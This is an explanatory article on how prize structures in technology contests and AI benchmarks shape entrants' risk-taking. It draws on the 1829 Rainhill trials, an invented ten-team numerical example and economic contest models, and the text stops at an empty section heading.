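# Risk-taking in technology prize contests, and how to design AI prizes and benchmarks

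## How technology contests work and what counts as risk

In a technology prize contest, a sponsor offers money for a technical result and lets the entrants decide how to achieve it. The sponsor, which may be a government agency, a company or a charity, also sets the rules. Entrants usually pay their own costs, and most of them lose. Such contests date back at least to 1829, when the directors of an English railway offered £500 for the best locomotive. In 2026 ARC Prize, which runs yearly contests in machine reasoning, offered $2 million across three competitions.

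An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare their systems. Once someone publishes a ranking of the results, the benchmark works much like a prize contest, except that developers compete for reputation and customers instead of cash.

Entrants in a technology contest choose which method to pursue as well as how hard to work, though sponsors tend to worry about effort. A team can refine a method it already understands or spend the same months on one that may work very well or not at all. How the sponsor awards prize money and measures results can push the team toward either choice.

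### Ways of paying

In a rank-order contest, or tournament, pay depends on a contestant's rank and not on the absolute size of its result, so a narrow win earns as much as a wide one. The prize schedule lists what each rank earns, and a schedule that gives the whole fund to first place is called winner-take-all. The same fund can be divided in very different ways. *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) describes a software contest in Mexico that randomly assigned entrants to one of two groups. One group competed for a single prize of $15,000. The other competed for ten prizes that also totaled $15,000, from $6,000 for first place down to $600 each for fifth to tenth.

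In a threshold prize, the sponsor pays only if an entry reaches a fixed level of performance. In 2025 ARC Prize promised $700,000 for a score of at least 85%, with the money to carry over to the next year if nobody reached it. According to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 1,455 teams sent in 15,154 entries and the best scored 24%, so nobody won the money.

Sponsors can also offer milestone prizes, smaller sums for progress before the contest ends. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, a 2026 contest for AI agents that must navigate unfamiliar game-like environments, combines all of these. The organisers reserve $700,000 of its $850,000 (82%) for the first agent to reach a threshold score of 100%. They guarantee $75,000 to the top five places ($40,000, $15,000, $10,000 and two prizes of $5,000) and set aside another $75,000 for teams that publish their code by one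 of two milestone dates. A team that thinks it can't score 100% is competing only for the other $150,000, and may plan its work differently from a team that is trying for the whole sum.

### Why a prize for rank can make people work

The economic theory of such contests began with the study of pay within firms. Lazear and Rosen (1981) argued in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* that a company president's salary is a prize that motivates the people still competing for it. This would explain why a president may earn three times what the same person earned as vice-president the day before, even though their skill hasn't tripled.

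In their model, each worker's output is the sum of skill, which the worker can build up at a cost, and luck, which nobody controls. The worker with the higher output gets the larger of two prizes. More skill raises the chance of winning, so a worker keeps investing until the next bit of skill costs more than the improvement in the odds is worth. That improvement is worth more when the gap between the prizes is larger. Suppose a sponsor changes its two prizes from $60,000 and $40,000 to $90,000 and $10,000. It spends the same total, but winning now brings $80,000 more than losing instead of $20,000, so both contestants have reason to work harder. Adding $10,000 to both prizes would make the contest more attractive to enter but would not change effort.

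Lazear and Rosen showed that, for workers who care only about their average earnings, a well-chosen pair of prizes awarded by rank produces the same efficient level of effort as paying for each unit of output. A fixed standard can also produce that effort, with one payment for those who beat the standard and a lower one for those who miss it, which is essentially a threshold prize. Rank is often easier to observe than output, because a judge can tell which of two machines is better without being able to say what either is worth.

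The paper's first footnote assumes that the worker cannot choose how large a part luck plays. This assumption matters a great deal for technology prizes because inventors can make that choice. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) model contestants who each choose both an amount of effort and the pattern of luck around it. Rank-based pay can encourage gambling in this model because a contestant in last place loses nothing more by falling further behind. Their historical example is the railway contest of 1829.

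### The Rainhill trials

The Rainhill trials of 1829 were, in modern terms, a winner-take-all prize with a qualifying threshold. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway was nearly complete, but engineers still disagreed about whether to move its trains with locomotives or with fixed steam engines beside the track that hauled wagons on ropes. The directors offered £500 for the most improved locomotive and held the trials on a level stretch of the line at Rainhill, near Liverpool. Under the conditions reprinted in the Peel Web's *The Rainhill Trials, 1829*, a six-ton engine had to pull twenty tons at ten miles an hour, with steam at no more than fifty pounds per square inch, and could cost no more than £550. Lighter engines could pull proportionately less.

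*On the Comparative Merits of Locomotive and Fixed Engines*, by Robert Stephenson, Locke and Henry Booth, is the fullest early account. Stephenson entered the winning engine and Booth, the railway's treasurer, had suggested the design of its boiler, so both had a stake in the result. The paper lists five entries. Two were withdrawn by their owners: *Cycloped*, which ran on horse power, and *Perseverance*, which could manage only five or six miles an hour. The builders of the three remaining serious contenders had made quite different bets.

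Timothy Hackworth's *Sans Pareil* was conventional, differing very little from the engines already at work on the Stockton and Darlington Railway. *Novelty*, by John Braithwaite and John Ericsson, carried its own fuel and water instead of pulling them in a separate tender, and fed its fire with a mechanical bellows. Stephenson's *Rocket* fell between the two. Its general plan was familiar, but twenty-five narrow tubes carried hot air through the boiler to heat the water faster, and Steamindex's *Henry Booth* identifies it as the first full-size locomotive with a boiler of that type.

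The rules set each engine's load by its weight, but nobody had settled how to weigh an engine without a tender, such as *Novelty*. This led to a dispute on the opening day, before *Novelty* had run a proper trial. The judges then printed new conditions requiring each engine to pull three times its own weight over twenty short round trips, seventy miles in all. The scoring rule could therefore fit an unusual design badly, a risk that Hackworth did not face.

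*Novelty*'s bellows failed on 7 October, a pipe from its pump burst on the 10th, and its builders gave up on the 14th after another pipe collapsed inside the boiler. The Science Museum Group's *Reconstruction of Novelty Locomotive* calls it fast but lightly built. *Sans Pareil* covered about 27 miles at a good speed before its water pump failed, but it burned more than twice as much coke as *Rocket* for each ton it moved a mile. *Rocket* finished the course and won the £500 prize, averaging 13.4 miles an hour at full speed over the first half and 14.2 over the second.

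Kim and colleagues interpret Rainhill as a choice between innovative designs, which had more potential and more chance of failure, and well-tested ones, which performed more consistently. That seems to describe the builders' choice accurately, but the results fit it less well. The conventional engine also broke down, and the engine that finished had an untried boiler. Each engine made only one or two serious runs, so nobody can say how much its performance would have varied over twenty.

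### Four meanings of risk

People who call a contest entry "risky" may mean any of four things, and Rainhill had all of them.

One kind of risk is the spread of performance, which is how widely a contestant's possible results vary around their average. The usual measure is the standard deviation. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average. *Novelty* probably had a large spread, since it could outrun most of its competitors one hour and be unable to run the next.

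Another sense of risk is novelty of approach, meaning how far a design departs from what already exists. Novelty often comes with a wider spread of results. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2015), in *Bias against novelty in science*, found that highly novel research papers vary more than others in how often later papers cite them. But the two are separate, because a team using a familiar method can still get widely varying results, for instance if it skips the tests that would have caught a bad batch.

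Outside harm is damage that a contestant's choices cause to people who are not taking part in the contest. Several thousand people came to watch at Rainhill, and a boiler explosion could have hurt them as well as the builders. A driver could get more power by holding the safety valve shut, so the directors required two valves, one of them out of the driver's reach. They also reserved the right to test any boiler with water at up to 150 pounds per square inch, three times the permitted steam pressure.

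The last risk is that a score overstates real quality. Stephenson and colleagues complained afterwards that the trial loads were too small. A light train lets an engine go faster than it would with a working load, but it also makes the engine look wasteful, because so much of the coke goes on moving the engine itself. They estimated that a working load would have cut *Rocket*'s fuel use from 1.63 to 1.13 pounds per ton hauled per mile. They concluded that nothing done at the trials was really better than what other engines were already doing every day. They were campaigning for locomotives against fixed engines, so they had an interest in saying that the trials made locomotives look worse than they were, but their point about the loads is sound. In AI, a score commonly overstates quality when a program has in effect memorised the answers to public test questions and does worse on new ones.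 Organisers guard against this by basing the final ranking on a hidden test set, which is evaluation data that contestants never see.

A contest can raise one kind of risk without changing another. The valve rule at Rainhill limited the danger to bystanders from a tied-down valve but left builders free to design the boiler as they liked. In the Mexican software contest, judges scored each entry on how novel it was, how well it worked, how easy it was to use, how many uses it had and how well it met the challenge. Graff Zivin and Lyons found that entries from the winner-take-all group scored clearly higher on novelty, 3.21 against 2.61 on their scale, but found no advantage for that group on the other four criteria. With only 42 entries, they could have missed modest differences. They did not measure the spread of performance, so their result does not show that a single large prize widens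 it. In the earlier working paper, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) reason that novel work makes both big successes and big failures more likely, which is plausible, but this is the premise of their study and not its finding.

### An invented contest with ten teams

An invented example with numbers makes arguments about spread easier to check. Suppose a sponsor has a fund of $1 million and ten teams are ready to compete for it. Judges will score each entry on a nominal 100-point scale. Each team must choose between a standard approach and a bold one, which take the same effort. Each team's result is an independent draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve).

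| | Standard approach | Bold approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70 | 65 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 15 |
| Range holding about two-thirds of results | 65 to 75 | 50 to 80 |
| Chance of scoring above 80 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Chance of scoring below 60 | 2.3% | 36.9% |

The scale is nominal because a bell curve has no upper limit. About one bold result in a hundred would score above 100, and the example keeps those scores. The bold approach scores five points lower on average but is about seven times as likely to score above 80. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the sponsor will use the entries. A sponsor who will use only the winner should look at the expected best score, which is the top entry's score averaged over many imagined runs of the contest. A sponsor who needs all ten entries to work will care much more about the bottom row of the table. The table does not show whether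 the bold approach is new, whether it endangers anyone, or whether the judges' scores can be trusted.

The sponsor must first decide how much risk it wants, and of which kind, because until then it cannot tell a good prize schedule from a bad one. It then divides the $1 million among the ranks, may hold some back for thresholds or milestones, and sets the deadlines. Next, it writes safety and accuracy rules to cover harms and errors whose consequences the teams would not bear. During the contest, it must decide how much to tell the teams about where they stand. It also needs a method for scoring entries. The judges at Rainhill learned on the opening day that this method should be chosen before the first team starts work.

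## Deciding how much risk the sponsor should want

How much risk a sponsor should want depends mainly on what it will do with the entries. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, note that a research department would rather have one outstanding idea and a hundred bad ones than 101 good ones. A sales department has the opposite preference about its salespeople, because it needs revenue from all of them. We can use the ten-team contest to quantify both preferences and those in between.

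### When only the best entry matters

Suppose the sponsor will use the winning entry and discard the other nine. It should then compare expected best scores. For n independent results from the same bell curve,

expected best score = average + spread × e(n),

where e(n) is the expected highest of n draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the exact formula, which for the top result is

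e(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The formula weights each value x by the chance that one draw lands there and the other n − 1 fall below it. For ten draws, the table *Expected values of normal order statistics* gives 1.53875, or about 1.54.

Ten standard entries therefore have an expected best score of 70 + 5 × 1.54, or 77.7. For ten bold entries, it is 65 + 15 × 1.54, or 88.1. Bold entries score five points lower on average, but their expected best score is more than ten points higher, which benefits the sponsor because it keeps only the best result.

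| Teams | e(n) | Best of all standard | Best of all bold | Gain from bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 65.0 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.8 | 73.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 75.8 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 77.7 | 88.1 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 79.3 | 93.0 | 13.7 |

With only one team, the sponsor should prefer the standard approach. With two teams, the bold approach is barely better, and its advantage grows as more teams enter. Scores above 100 contribute only about half a point of the 88.1, so capping scores at 100 would not change the conclusion.

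For a sponsor that only needs an entry good enough to do a job, the right measure is the chance that at least one entry reaches the required score, rather than the expected best score. If the job requires a score of 80, ten standard teams have a 21% chance of producing at least one such entry, and ten bold teams have an 82% chance. If 70 is enough, the chances are 99.9% for the standard teams and 99.0% for the bold teams, so the sponsor has no reason to prefer bold teams.

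### Whether more entrants help

The table assumes that teams work equally hard however many rivals they have. Economists have generally expected teams to work less hard as the field grows, since each extra rival lowers everyone's chance of winning. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, a larger field reduces each contestant's effort but gives the sponsor more chances at a very good entry. They found that open entry can be best when the sponsor cares mostly about the top entry, but not when it cares only about the average.

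Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested this on 9,661 small software contests that the company TopCoder ran between 2001 and 2007. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three programming problems, which a computer scored. TopCoder divided the several hundred entrants into "rooms" of no more than 20, and they competed mainly against others in their room. Every room in a division got the same problems, so the researchers could compare rooms of different sizes on each of 645 problems. Room sizes differed largely because entrants did not divide evenly into twenties and some didn't show up. The researchers also adjusted for the skill ratings of the people in each room.

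They measured a problem's uncertainty by the number of fields it drew on. In one single-field problem, contestants had to find how many playing cards an overlapping stack needs to reach a given distance past the edge of a table. This required only a standard piece of mathematics, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Another problem, about passing and shooting in basketball, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it.

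| Change in score per added rival | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.63 | −0.88 (not significant) |
| Single-field problems | −8.07 | −5.46 |
| Multi-field problems | −2.32 | +2.19 |

Extra rivals lowered the average score on both kinds of problem. On single-field problems they also lowered the top score, so the additional attempts did not make up for the weaker effort. On multi-field problems the top score rose by 2.19. This difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but Boudreau and colleagues do not report a separate test of whether the rise differs from zero.

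This is good evidence that a sponsor looking for one excellent answer should open the contest widely when nobody knows the right method, and limit entry when the method is routine. It is weaker evidence about large technology prizes, because nearly all the rooms held 15 to 20 people, who worked for little more than an hour and had no budget to commit. The researchers also did not observe anyone choosing between a safe method and a risky one.

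### When the sponsor uses more than the winner

Many sponsors use several entries. In Samsung's Smart App Challenge, for example, the company paid prizes for the best few apps but put a larger number in its online store (Körpeoğlu, 2015).

In the ten-team contest, a sponsor that will use the top three entries should still want teams to take the bold approach, because those three would average 81.0, compared with 75.3 under the standard approach. The advantage shrinks as the sponsor uses more entries, and the standard approach gives a better average once it uses seven or more.

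A sponsor may also value the winner most and still get something from the rest. Terwiesch and Xu represent this with a weight w between 0 and 1:

sponsor's payoff = w × best score + (1 − w) × average score.

In the example, all-bold entries give a higher payoff than all-standard ones once w exceeds about 0.32. A sponsor who cares twice as much about the average as about the winner therefore still does slightly better with bold entries.

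The sponsor should instead prefer the standard approach if every entry has to work. Suppose the sponsor will install all ten systems at different sites, and any system scoring below 60 fails in use. The chance that all ten work is 79% with the standard approach and 1% with the bold one.

### When the teams fail together

The figure of 88.1 also depends on the ten bold results being independent. If all ten teams bet on the same untried method and it doesn't work, all ten will fail.

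A correlation r between the teams' results measures how far they rise and fall together. For bell curves with the same correlation between every pair, the expected best score becomes

average + spread × √(1 − r) × e(n).

At a correlation of 0.5, ten bold entries have an expected best score of 81.3. At about 0.70, their expected best score is no higher than that of ten independent standard entries, and at 1 it is 65, the same as for a single bold entry.

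In that last case, the sponsor would do better with a mixture. One bold team and nine independent standard teams have an expected best score of about 79.2, higher than either ten standard teams or ten identical bold ones. The first team to try a new method adds a real chance of a very high score, but more teams using the same method add little if they all succeed or fail together.

A sponsor should therefore count the different methods being tried as well as the teams. *Innovation Contests with Distinct Approaches* (Block 2023) finds that contests which ignore the method are generally inefficient, partly because teams using the same promising method tend to succeed or fail together. It proposes separate prizes for different methods. *Inducing Variety* (Letina and Schmutzler 2019) shows that a suitably designed contest can lead suppliers to try different approaches when nobody knows which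 is best.

### When an attempt can hurt other people

The sponsor benefits from the best score once, but every attempt can cause outside harm, including the nine that lose. Let h be the average harm from a bold attempt over and above that from a standard one, measured in the same points as the score. With ten teams, the sponsor should prefer the bold approach only if

88.08 − 10h > 77.69,

which means that h must be below 1.04 points.

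To express the break-even harm in dollars, the sponsor has to decide what a point is worth. At $50,000 a point, it is about $52,000 per attempt. A 1% chance of an accident costing $5.2 million would reach that amount.

Adding teams beyond ten makes the test harder to pass. Twenty bold teams have a larger advantage in expected best score, 13.7 points, but twice as many attempts can cause harm, so the break-even harm falls to 0.68 points per attempt. Even when harm is below the break-even, the sponsor may have too many bold teams. If each attempt causes one point of harm, ten bold teams are slightly better than ten standard ones, but eight bold teams would be better still, because the ninth would raise the expected best score by only 0.92 points.

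This calculation treats a small chance of a disaster as equal to a smaller loss that is certain. A sponsor that could not accept the disaster, whatever the benefit, should rule out the dangerous attempts directly. Since h measures harm to outsiders, a sponsor that counts only its own losses will set h too low.

### When contestants want more risk than the sponsor

Even a sponsor that cares only about the best result can get more risk-taking than it wants. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) explains why with a model in which two firms each choose a research project and society uses only the better result. The firm that produced it receives its full value, and the other firm gets nothing. If the two results are worth 80 and 82, the winning firm collects 82, although its work made society better off by only 2.

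This gap affects how much risk the firms take. In one of their examples, a firm's rival will get a result between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. The firm can choose a project with the same range or one with the same average but a range from 3 to 6. The wider range raises the expected value of the better result from 4.67 to 4.89, so society gains 0.22. The firm's own expected income rises by 0.28, because it also takes 0.06 from its rival. The riskier project benefits society here, but the firm would pay up to 0.28 extra for it, while society should pay no more than 0.22.

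Dasgupta and Maskin prove that firms take too much risk if very good results are not too rare. The proof holds if x × f(x) keeps rising as x rises, where f(x) is the probability density of a result x. The bell curves in the ten-team contest fall too quickly at high x to meet this condition, so the proof does not show whether those teams would take too much risk.

They also conclude that competing firms choose projects that are too similar. Suppose, for example, that a sponsor offers a $1 million prize for a solution worth $1 million. Two teams each have a 50% chance of success, and they split the prize if both succeed. If they use the same method and always succeed or fail together, the chance of a solution is 50% and each team expects $250,000. If one team switches to an unrelated method with the same odds, the chance of a solution rises to 75%. That is worth another $250,000, but the team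 that switches gains only $125,000 of it and its rival gains the rest. If the unrelated method costs $200,000 more to develop, the team won't switch, even though switching would add more value than it costs.

Other economists have reached different conclusions about similarity. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society preferred correlation as such, and that the gap between private and social risk depended on how lopsided the distribution of results was. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, found that stronger competition increases the variety of projects that firms develop. A sponsor should compare the proposed methods before assuming that they are too similar.

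*Competitive Problem Solving and the Optimal Prize Schemes* (Suzuki, 2010) gives more specific conditions under which contestants take too much risk. In its model, two contestants race to solve a problem, the first to finish wins the whole prize, and the sponsor wants a solution as soon as possible. Each contestant can use a safe method, whose duration only that contestant knows, or a risky one, which may be very quick or very slow. If any contestants use the safe method, they are the ones who can finish it fastest, and slower ones gamble on the risky method.

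Contestants take too much risk when the problem is "difficult" for the risky method, meaning that the method can take a very long time and is unlikely to finish in even half that time. For example, a team might need twelve months with the safe method and expect its rival to need less. Finishing second pays nothing, so the team may prefer a risky method that has a 10% chance of succeeding in three months but otherwise takes five years. If both teams choose the risky method, there is an 81% chance that the sponsor waits five years for something it could have had in one. In Suzuki's model, a suitable second prize can remove this excess risk-taking.

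When the risky method is very likely to beat even the fastest safe one, both contestants choose it, which is what the sponsor wants. If the risky method is difficult, a sponsor that cares most about limiting the longest possible wait does better to hire one contestant, who will choose the safe method because there is no rival. All of this assumes that a safe method exists. Suzuki notes that without one, "excessive" risk has no clear meaning, and many of the most ambitious technology prizes may have no safe method.

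### Questions to answer in writing

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Your Innovation Contests* advises leaders to match a contest's design to their organisation's objectives. A sponsor should write those objectives down before it chooses a prize, because once entries arrive it will be tempted to adjust them to fit an impressive winner. It should answer at least these questions:

- How many of the entries will we use, and what will happen if one of them fails in use?
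- What is the lowest score that would be useful to us, and how much is each point above it worth in dollars?
- Does a safe method already exist that would reach that score, and how long would it take?
- How many different methods do we expect teams to try, and could a single cause make most of them fail?
- Who outside the contest could an attempt hurt, including an attempt that loses, and how much expected harm per attempt would we accept?
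- Is there any accident that we would not accept at any probability the teams could realistically achieve?

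## Predicting when contestants will gamble

A sponsor that knows how much risk it wants teams to take still has to predict how much they will take. Each team will favour the method that gives it the best chance of a prize, whether or not that method suits the sponsor. A short probability argument shows when this method will be the one with more variable results.

### Beating a cut-off

To win a prize for rank, a team has to beat a cut-off set by its rivals' scores. With one prize, the cut-off is the best rival's score. With three equal prizes, it is the third-best rival's score, because any team that beats that score finishes in the top three.

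Suppose a team knew the cut-off c in advance. If its results follow a bell curve with average m and spread s, then

chance of winning = 1 − Φ((c − m) / s),

where Φ(x) is again the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. A larger spread helps when the cut-off is above the team's average and hurts when it is below. A team that averages 70 and needs 75 has a 16% chance with a spread of 5 and a 37% chance with a spread of 15. If it needs only 65, the chances are 84% and 63%, so the smaller spread is better.

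Teams don't know the cut-off beforehand, but they can often tell whether it will be above or below their average result. Suppose ten teams have independent, symmetric results with the same average. Each of a team's nine rivals then has an even chance of scoring above that average. The cut-off is above the average whenever at least as many rivals score above it as there are prizes.

| Equal prizes among ten teams | Chance that the cut-off is above the average |
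|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 91.0% |
| 5 | 50.0% |
| 7 | 9.0% |
| 9 | 0.2% |

Extra spread therefore helps a team when fewer than half of the teams win, hurts it when more than half win, and makes no difference when exactly half win.

*Risk Behavior in Response to Quotas and Contests* (Gaba and Kalra, 1999) developed this argument for sales staff, who can rely on a few existing customers or try to win larger ones from competitors. It showed that staff will choose the riskier option if only the top few win a sales contest, and the safer one if a high proportion win. A high sales quota also encourages risk, and a low one caution, since a quota is a cut-off that the employer fixes. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) put the dividing line at half of the contestants winning.

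Gaba and Kalra point out that because pay jumps at the cut-off, even a cautious contestant can do better by gambling when the cut-off is high, and one who enjoys risk can do better by playing safe when it is low.

The one-half rule assumes equal averages, but a method with a larger spread may also have a lower average. In that case the two methods give the same chance of winning at a break-even cut-off of

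(bold spread × standard average − standard spread × bold average) / (bold spread − standard spread).

In the ten-team contest this is (15 × 70 − 5 × 65) / 10, or 72.5. A team that expects to need more than 72.5 should choose the bold approach.

### One bold team against nine standard ones

Suppose the sponsor gives the whole $1 million to first place. If all ten teams use the standard approach, each has a 10% chance of winning. Now let one of them switch to the bold approach. The best of its nine rivals will score 77.4 on average, and will score above 72.5 in 96% of contests. Taking every possible rival score into account, the bold team's chance is

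∫ φ(z) Φ(3z − 1)⁹ dz = 20.8%.

Here z is the bold team's result, measured in standard deviations from its average, so its score is 65 + 15z. Φ(3z − 1) is the chance that one standard team scores lower, and its ninth power is the chance that all nine do.

The team has lowered its average score by five points but doubled its chance of winning. Its expected prize rises from $100,000 to $208,000, while the other nine teams' chances fall to 8.8% each. If only one team is bold, its chance of winning stays above 10% until the bold approach averages about 12 points less than the standard one.

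The other teams can make the same calculation, so the choice has to make sense whatever they do.

| Bold teams among the nine rivals | Chance of winning with the standard approach | Chance of winning with the bold approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 14.6% |
| 9 | 3.8% | 10.0% |

The bold approach is better no matter how many rivals are bold, including the numbers the table leaves out, so it is what economists call a dominant strategy. The contest's only equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing just its own choice, is therefore for all ten teams to go bold. Gaba and colleagues reach the same conclusion for contests with few winners.

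The teams collectively gain nothing from this, since each is back to a 10% chance of winning. The outcome suits a sponsor that wants one excellent entry, but not a sponsor that needs all ten systems to work.

Adding prizes weakens the incentive to gamble. Because the bold approach has a lower average result, the incentive disappears before there are enough prizes for half the teams. With two equal prizes, a lone bold team competing against nine standard ones has a 26% chance of winning one, compared with 20% if it also took the standard approach. With three prizes, the chances are almost equal, at 30.2% and 30%. With four, the bold approach lowers the team's chance from 40% to 34%.

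### When contestants also choose how hard to work

In the ten-team contest, both approaches take the same effort. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) let contestants choose both their effort and their level of risk, and found that they choose high risk and then low effort.

For example, if two equally good teams each have a spread of 5, an extra point of quality raises a team's chance of beating the other by about 5.6 percentage points. With a $1 million prize, that point is worth $56,000 to the team. If both teams have a spread of 15, luck affects the result more, and the same point raises the chance by only 1.9 percentage points, worth $19,000. Both teams will then do less work. Each still wins half the time and saves some effort, but the sponsor pays the same prize for worse entries.

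This doesn't require an agreement between the teams. If only one of them moves to a spread of 15, the value of an extra point of quality falls to $25,000 for both. Each team therefore has a reason to increase its spread, at least if doing so costs nothing, as Hvide's model assumes.

Hvide's remedy is to reward the contestant whose output comes closest to a finite target, rather than the one with the highest output. A large spread in possible output then no longer helps, because output far above the target loses, as does output far below it. This remedy has limited use for technology prizes, since few sponsors would want to reject an entry for being too good.

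The collapse in effort may also be less likely than Hvide's model suggests. In a 2022 version of *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim and colleagues let contestants add any fair gamble to their effort, provided the result can't fall below zero. A fair gamble doesn't change the average, so a contestant's average result equals their effort. Someone who works half as hard can reach a given high result only half as often, so contestants still have a reason to work.

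When gambling is allowed, each contestant's equilibrium effort x in Kim and colleagues' model satisfies x × c′(x) = 1/n, where n is the number of contestants, the prize is worth 1 and c′(x) is the marginal cost of effort. If the total cost is the square of effort, ten contestants each choose an effort of 0.22. When the rules forbid gambling, they randomize their effort and average 0.18. With this cost function, gambling lowers average effort if there are five or fewer contestants and raises it if there are six or more. Kim and colleagues prove that gambling raises average effort in any sufficiently large contest in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

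Most technology contests have this kind of floor, because an entry that doesn't work at all scores zero. We can therefore be more confident that teams will gamble than that they will also stop working hard.

### Choosing to be different

A team can also improve its chances by doing well when its rivals do badly. In a model by Gaba and colleagues, contestants choose how closely their results move with everyone else's. A contestant should do something different from the others when fewer than half win, and do what they do when more than half win, since it is then unlikely to be one of the few who fail.

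Using a different approach from rivals can raise a team's chance of winning as much as using a bold method. Suppose nine standard teams all build on the same software library, so that their results have a correlation of 0.5. A tenth team that also uses the library has a 10% chance of winning. If it builds on something unrelated, with the same average of 70 and the same spread of 5, its chance rises to 20.9%. This is because the other nine teams tend to score low together in years when the library works poorly, and the tenth team can then win with an ordinary result.

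A sponsor that wants variety will welcome this, but may still get too little variety because a team that switches to a different method may receive only part of the value it adds. The earlier two-team example shows this.

### Gambling at a loss

So far, each team has chosen once. In a long contest, a team can look at what it has built and decide whether to keep changing it. *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) shows that contestants in this position may keep gambling even when it makes their results worse on average.

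In the model, every contestant starts with the same value, say 100, and watches it rise and fall at random. Contestants can't see each other's values. Each decides when to stop, must stop if the value reaches zero, and wins the whole prize if it finishes highest. The value usually drifts downwards, as a gambler's money does in a casino, so a contestant who cared about the value rather than the prize would stop at once.

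If all the others did stop at 100, however, the last contestant could carry on until it reached 101 or went bankrupt. At fair odds it would reach 101 about 99% of the time and win the whole prize. The others can see this too, so they also keep going, and everyone has to aim higher. For a fair gamble with n contestants, the chance of finishing at or below a value x settles at

(x / (100n))^(1/(n − 1)),

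up to a highest possible value of 100n. With ten contestants, the average is still 100, but half of them finish below 2. The best of the ten averages 526.

Those results would suit a sponsor that uses only the winning entry, but an unfavourable gamble can lead to large average losses. Suppose the value moves randomly by about 1 a day and also falls by 0.015 a day on average. Seel and Strack's formula then implies that ten contestants will finish with an average of 46, less than half of what they started with. Two contestants would lose at most about 9% on average, however steep the average daily fall.

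A better gamble can lead to bigger losses, because contestants stay in it longer. They quickly give up on a terrible gamble, and they lose little on a nearly fair one. The published version, *Gambling in contests* (2013), finds that losses are largest when the drift is moderately negative.

A technology team faces a similar choice when it has a working prototype and could replace one more part before the deadline. If the prototype will probably finish third as it stands, the change may be worth trying even if it makes the prototype worse on average. The model applies best when teams can test their own systems privately and react to the results. In the two-contestant version, if each contestant had to fix a stopping date at the start, both would stop immediately whenever the drift was negative.

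Seel and Strack note that paying in proportion to absolute performance would remove the problem, because contestants would then bear their own average losses. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) finds that when pay depends on rank, more unequal prizes make the equilibrium riskier. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) finds the same in a model where contestants must spend more to get better results.

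### Leaders and followers

The cut-off argument also predicts that contestants who are behind will gamble and those who are ahead will not. In *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004) conclude that a contestant should maximise its spread in a weak position and minimise it in a strong one. They also conclude that an intermediate spread is sometimes best for contestants in the middle.

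Suppose two teams each have one change left to make, and one leads by ten points. The effect of a safe change has a spread of 5 points. A bold change has a spread of 15 points and adds five points less on average. If both teams make the safe change, the follower has an 8% chance of winning. If only the follower makes the bold change, its chance is 17%. The leader does better with the safe change, because if it also gambled, the follower's chance would rise to 32%.

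In Seel and Strack's model, a contestant that starts behind gambles to catch up. If one contestant starts with 100 and the other with 60, the weaker one gambles until it has either reached 100 or lost everything. If it reaches 100, it then plays as its rival does. At fair odds, it goes bankrupt in this first stage 40% of the time, so an uneven field can produce more bankruptcies than an even one.

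However, leaders don't always play safe. In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) studies two contestants who can see each other's progress. At every moment, each decides whether to drop out or pay to continue. Those who continue choose between a safe action, which makes steady progress, and a risky one, whose progress varies. The leader can complete the project at any time and take the whole prize.

A follower who stays in the contest always takes the risky action, however poor its average return. If the follower played safe, the leader could do the same and the gap would never close, so the follower would do better to leave than to keep paying for a contest it could not win. Once the follower is far enough behind, even the risky action isn't worth the cost, and the follower drops out.

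What the leader does depends on how much faster the risky action is on average:

- If it is no faster than the safe action, the leader plays safe.
- If it is much faster, both contestants use it, because it is worth using for its own sake.
- If it is only somewhat faster, the leader plays safe while the contest is close but takes the risk when the follower is about to give up.

Liu calls the leader's reason for taking risks in the last case a preemptive motive. A little more progress would push the follower out and make victory certain, and the leader is so far ahead that a bad result would probably not let the follower catch up. By then the follower is also taking risks, to stay in the contest.

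"Somewhat faster" has an exact meaning in the model. Let π be the extra average progress from the risky action and σ its spread over a year. The leader's preemptive motive appears when π/σ is above zero but below

½ × √(r + λ) × f(λP/c),

where r is the yearly interest rate, λ is the leader's rate of success, P is the prize and c is the yearly cost of continuing. The function f rises from 0 to 1 as the contest becomes more profitable. With an interest rate of 5%, a success rate of 0.5 a year and λP equal to twice the cost, the limit is about 0.25. The leader will then gamble to drive out a rival only if the extra average progress is less than a quarter of the yearly spread.

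A larger prize or a lower cost keeps the follower in the contest longer. Without the risky action, even a slight lead would make the follower drop out. A sponsor that bans late gambles may therefore lose some contestants. Liu's model has only two contestants, and each always knows the other's exact position. Teams in a real contest rarely know this unless the sponsor tells them.

### Overconfident contestants

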